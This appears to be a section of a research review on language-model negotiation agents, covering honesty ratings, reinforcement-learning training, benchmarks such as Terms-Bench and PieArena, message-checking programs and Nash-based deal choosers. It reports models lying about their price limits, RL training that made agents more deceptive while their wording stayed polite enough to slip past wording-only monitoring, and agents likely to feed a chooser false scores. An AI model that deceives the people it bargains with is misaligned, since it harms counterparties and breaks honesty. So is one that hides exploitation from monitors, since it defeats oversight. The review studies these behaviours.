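GPT-5.2 also read the conversations and rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 is a misleading claim and 2 is withholding information without misleading. When one side was informed, the informed agent's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. Uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, slightly above the neutral score of 2.

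In the bread trial, the seller, Claude Opus 4.7, had a true limit of $1.32 but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. They traded at $2.30, which exceeded the Nash price of $1.98 by 24% of the surplus. The lie may have helped the seller, but across the trials informed agents misled their partners and still got less than half of the surplus.

Opus 4.7 was the least honest model, with an average honesty score of 1.11 across all conditions, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B scored about 1.36. The models' average gains were almost identical, but this doesn't show whether dishonesty increases a model's gains, because each model played only against itself. In every completed deal, the two copies shared the whole surplus, so their average gain was always half of it.

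The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained a buyer and a seller separately, each against an untrained partner, using two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO.

The trained buyer lowered prices by about 45 per cent of the surplus in the condition it had trained in, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. If the price had started at the midpoint, a shift of that size would leave the seller with 5 per cent of the surplus. The trained seller raised prices by 35 per cent of the surplus with GRPO and 47 per cent with CISPO, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively. With CISPO, the average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have paid, so on average the buyer lost money by agreeing.

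Bargaining harder also lowered the seller's deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The CISPO seller got higher prices than the GRPO seller, but its average gain rose less, by 0.18 of the surplus compared with 0.31.

Training one model to play both roles against itself didn't bring prices back to the middle. When the seller was uninformed, this training with CISPO moved prices a further 0.21 of the surplus towards the seller. The two sides' combined gains fell from 0.90 to 0.83 of the surplus because more talks failed. The messages stayed polite and vague while the price demands became more extreme, so a platform that monitored only the wording could miss the change.

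### What the grocery trials can't show

With one price and utilities that rise in proportion to money, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose the midpoint, as does splitting the difference. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model bargains according to Nash's axioms. A better test would use a problem where the rules give different results, such as the earlier division in which B's utility was the square root of its share. An agent that splits the resource equally would give A 0.5, while Nash's rule gives A 0.667.

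The pricing rule may also have helped. It set the price of a deal at the average of the two offers, which pulls the price towards the middle whenever the offers cross. The researchers found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with alternating offers but report no detailed results.

The researchers generated 4,561 scenarios with prices of up to $10,000, but the experiments used only ten cheap items. Agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they had no reputation to protect. Because a deal was always worthwhile, the high deal rates don't show that the models can walk away when they should.

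### Using what an agent knows about its partner

When a contract has several terms, both sides can gain by trading one term for another. For example, a buyer who needs a car quickly can pay more for early delivery from a seller who doesn't mind delivering early. Finding such trades requires knowing what the other side values.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models use what they know about the other side's priorities. Model buyers and sellers negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent's utility was a weighted sum over the terms, with random weights. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B for the main experiments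 and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

The agents' private reasoning showed that they identified their partner's priorities early and accurately, but they didn't use this knowledge well. The buyer's average utility rose and the seller's fell whichever side had the information, even when only the seller was informed. In the grocery trials, by contrast, the uninformed side gained in either role.

Cosentino and colleagues also compared successive offers and found that an agent that conceded something its partner wanted often got nothing it wanted in return. Sellers were more accommodating overall, and the final agreement depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on the agents' utilities. Giving both sides the list raised their combined utility only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where an agent's ideal contract gives it a utility of 1.

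The study measures how far agreements are from the Nash solution and from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract, which suits a negotiation with many terms. But it sets each agent's no-deal payoff to its utility from the worst contract allowed, so the Nash solution depends on the limits the researchers set for each term. For example, allowing a longer delivery period could make an agent's worst contract worse and move the Nash solution, even if the agent's real alternatives were unchanged.

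Older negotiation programs often handle these skills separately. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* describes a standard design from 2014 that divides an agent into a bidding strategy, a model of the opponent and a rule for accepting offers. In those terms, the agents in the car negotiations had a good model of the opponent and a weak bidding strategy. Telling them to name a concession and a demand before each offer made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

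Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, found a similar weakness in bargaining over a single price. Their benchmark, Terms-Bench, pairs each model with a scripted opponent whose price limit, urgency and attitude the model has to infer. Because the evaluators know the script, they can calculate how well the best possible strategy would do. They tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each.

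In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden traits. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its normal result and the best strategy's. Without this help, the leading models' estimates of these traits stayed just as inaccurate or got worse over ten rounds. All 13 models also did worse when the opponent's messages contained reliable hints about its attitude, losing between 0.009 and 0.063 of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

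### Larger gains, but not always balanced ones

An owner usually wants its agent to get as much as possible, and Terms-Bench scores models on that basis. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and took 70 per cent of the surplus in its deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from ByteDance, took 52 per cent and came second to last, ahead of only GPT-4o-mini. Judged against the Nash solution, the order would be reversed, because Doubao's average share was almost exactly half. Both models reached a deal in more than 99 per cent of the cases where one was possible. (The scripted opponent concedes by fixed rules, so this doesn't show how two language models would divide the surplus between them.)

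*PieArena* gives more information about balance, because it records both the total gain and how the parties divide it. If the total is G and one side's share is s, the Nash product is G² × s × (1 − s). An evaluator could therefore calculate the Nash product of every deal, although the benchmark's rankings use only the shares.

In one of its cases, a negotiation over a job offer, 23 pairs of business students captured 87.4 per cent of the largest possible total on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96 per cent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents captured 80 per cent. A pair with a higher total can still have a lower Nash product. For example, two students who captured the average amount and divided it evenly would have a Nash product about 30 per cent higher than two GPT-5 agents who captured 96 per cent and divided it 80 to 20.

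*PieArena* also tested the models with extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90 per cent and GPT-5, which gained less, to 97. This result and the failure of the one-step trade plans in the car negotiations suggest that weaker negotiators need more help keeping a plan across rounds than making a single offer. The evidence is tentative because the two studies used different models and tasks.

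Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate the quantity and payment in a supply contract. The buyer knew something about demand that the seller didn't. Over 9,840 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the surplus available with full information, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and at the discount rates in the study this delay cost between 21 and 34 per cent of the available surplus.

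The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. These contracts count towards the deal rate, but the Nash rule would have excluded them.

The division of the surplus depended heavily on which company had made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The overall average was close to even, at 53.5 per cent, only because these differences cancelled out. With one Alibaba model, the buyer got 91 per cent. If the surplus is money and both sides have equal weight, that split achieves only a third of the maximum Nash product.

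Liang and Xu, however, compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium rather than an even split. In this equilibrium, each side acts in its own best interest given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs sensibly as it sees the other's offers. As in the alternating-offers model, the benchmark depends on how patient the two sides are. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. An owner can therefore also misstate its preferences for a better deal by writing a level of patience into the prompt that differs from its own.

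It is less clear whether the stronger model always gets more. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Up to ten agents allocated items, negotiated treaties or chose public projects. More capable models raised joint efficiency but also took more from weaker ones, and play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability increased within the current range of models. Differences in ability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably improve their results.

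Liang and Xu found the same advantage within a single company's models. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent against the same GPT-5.2 seller. But the advantage didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's strongest model was the weakest seller when paired with other companies' models, keeping only 27 per cent of the surplus.

If a stronger agent raises the total gain and takes all of the increase, the Nash product can still rise if the weaker agent keeps what it had. The product may fall if the weaker agent ends up with less. For example, going from gains of (5, 5) to (10, 2) raises the total from 10 to 12 but lowers the product from 25 to 20. Separate figures for efficiency and exploitation don't show whether the product rose or fell.

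Only two of these studies compare deals with the Nash solution directly.

| Study | Subject of the negotiation | Main benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| *Used Car Salesbots?* | Price of a cheap item | Nash price |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Ten terms of a car purchase | Each side's utility, with distance to the Nash solution among other measures |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Price, against a scripted opponent | Agent's share of the surplus and the best strategy's result |
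| *PieArena* | Business-school cases | Largest total gain and each side's share |
| Liang and Xu | Quantity and payment in a supply contract | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Items, treaties and public projects | Joint efficiency and what stronger agents take from weaker ones |

### Checking messages between agents

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets them find each other and exchange tasks and messages but doesn't check whether their deals are any good. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a program that checks each message between agents before passing it on. The program sends back messages that break the rules, such as an offer made out of turn or one that allocates more than is available. If an agent makes an offer that is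 worse for itself than its last one, the program passes it on but flags it as a possible mistake.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's main task, two agents divided 100 units each of resources A and B. Agent 1 valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and agent 2 had the opposite values. Dividing both resources equally gives each agent a utility of 150, while giving all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2 gives each 200. Albayaydh and Zhao scored each deal by the agents' total utility as a percentage of the highest possible total. If both agents get zero utility when they fail to agree, the deal with the highest total is also the Nash solution, but the equal division reaches 75 per cent of the maximum total and only 56 per cent of the maximum Nash product.

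Each condition had 30 trials with each of two models from Meta, and the values varied somewhat. The table shows the average score of completed deals, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Free conversation | Required message format | Format plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 (0.102) | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.782 (0.083) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.761 (0.093) | 0.835 (0.066) | 0.828 (0.058) |

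In free conversation, both models did about as well as an equal split would have. The required format brought both models' agreement rate to 100 per cent and helped Llama 4 Scout find better deals. Checking made little difference to the average scores. It made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, but the slightly smaller spread for Llama 4 Scout could easily be chance.

The checks cover only the form of the messages, so they can't show whether an offer is close to the Nash solution. Their one clear use here is to stop an agent from making a deal that the rules don't allow.

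A second task shows that agents can reach good outcomes without being honest. Three agents bid for one item, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy, as in the earlier telephone example. With each model, the agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions. The winning bid always matched the winner's true value with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1.

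Larger groups had more trouble reaching agreement. When three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, they succeeded in 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to the small model and partly to the experiment's design, which required all three agents to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds.

### Adding a program that chooses the deal

A designer could leave the conversation to the language models and have an ordinary program choose the deal with the highest Nash product. There is little evidence so far that anyone has done this. The studies above use the Nash solution, if at all, to score deals the agents reached by themselves.

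*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025), a system for sharing the capacity of a mobile network, comes close in structure. Its language-model agents represent different services on the network, such as fast broadband, connections with very short delays and large numbers of simple devices. The process has four steps.

1. The people responsible for each service describe what they need in ordinary language, and their agents turn this into numerical requirements.
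2. An evolutionary search program called NSGA-II looks for ways to divide bandwidth, computing power, transmission power and storage. It typically finds 20 to 40 that are Pareto-optimal by its criteria, and the system offers the agents three of them.
3. Each agent says which offer it prefers and why, and a mediator, also a language model, recommends one. They continue until everyone accepts the same offer.
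4. The network puts the chosen division into effect.

The mediator tries to balance the agents' aims, but neither it nor the search program calculates a Nash product. The search program picks the three offers for variety, measuring how far each lies from its neighbours.

Its offers may not even be Pareto-optimal for the agents. The search compares total throughput, delay, cost and energy use across the network, so it treats two divisions with the same totals as equally good, even if one service does much better under the first and another under the second.

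On a test network, Agoran increased the throughput of the broadband service by 37 per cent and cut delays for the service that needed fast responses by 73 per cent, compared with a fixed allocation. Agents using GPT-4.1 typically agreed after one round of discussion, in about two seconds, which shows that language models can choose quickly from a short list of workable deals. These measurements don't show whether the choice was balanced, although three human raters gave the GPT-4.1 negotiations 4.8 out of 5 for fairness.

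Adding a Nash chooser to such a system would take little computation, because there are only three offers to compare. A chooser would suit models that understand what each side wants but negotiate poorly. Getting honest scores would be harder. The grocery sellers misled buyers about their limits without being trained to, and Llama 3.1 rarely bid its true value even when honesty was its best strategy. Because an agent can gain by lying under the Nash rule, an owner who trained its agent for profit would probably teach it to give the chooser false scores.
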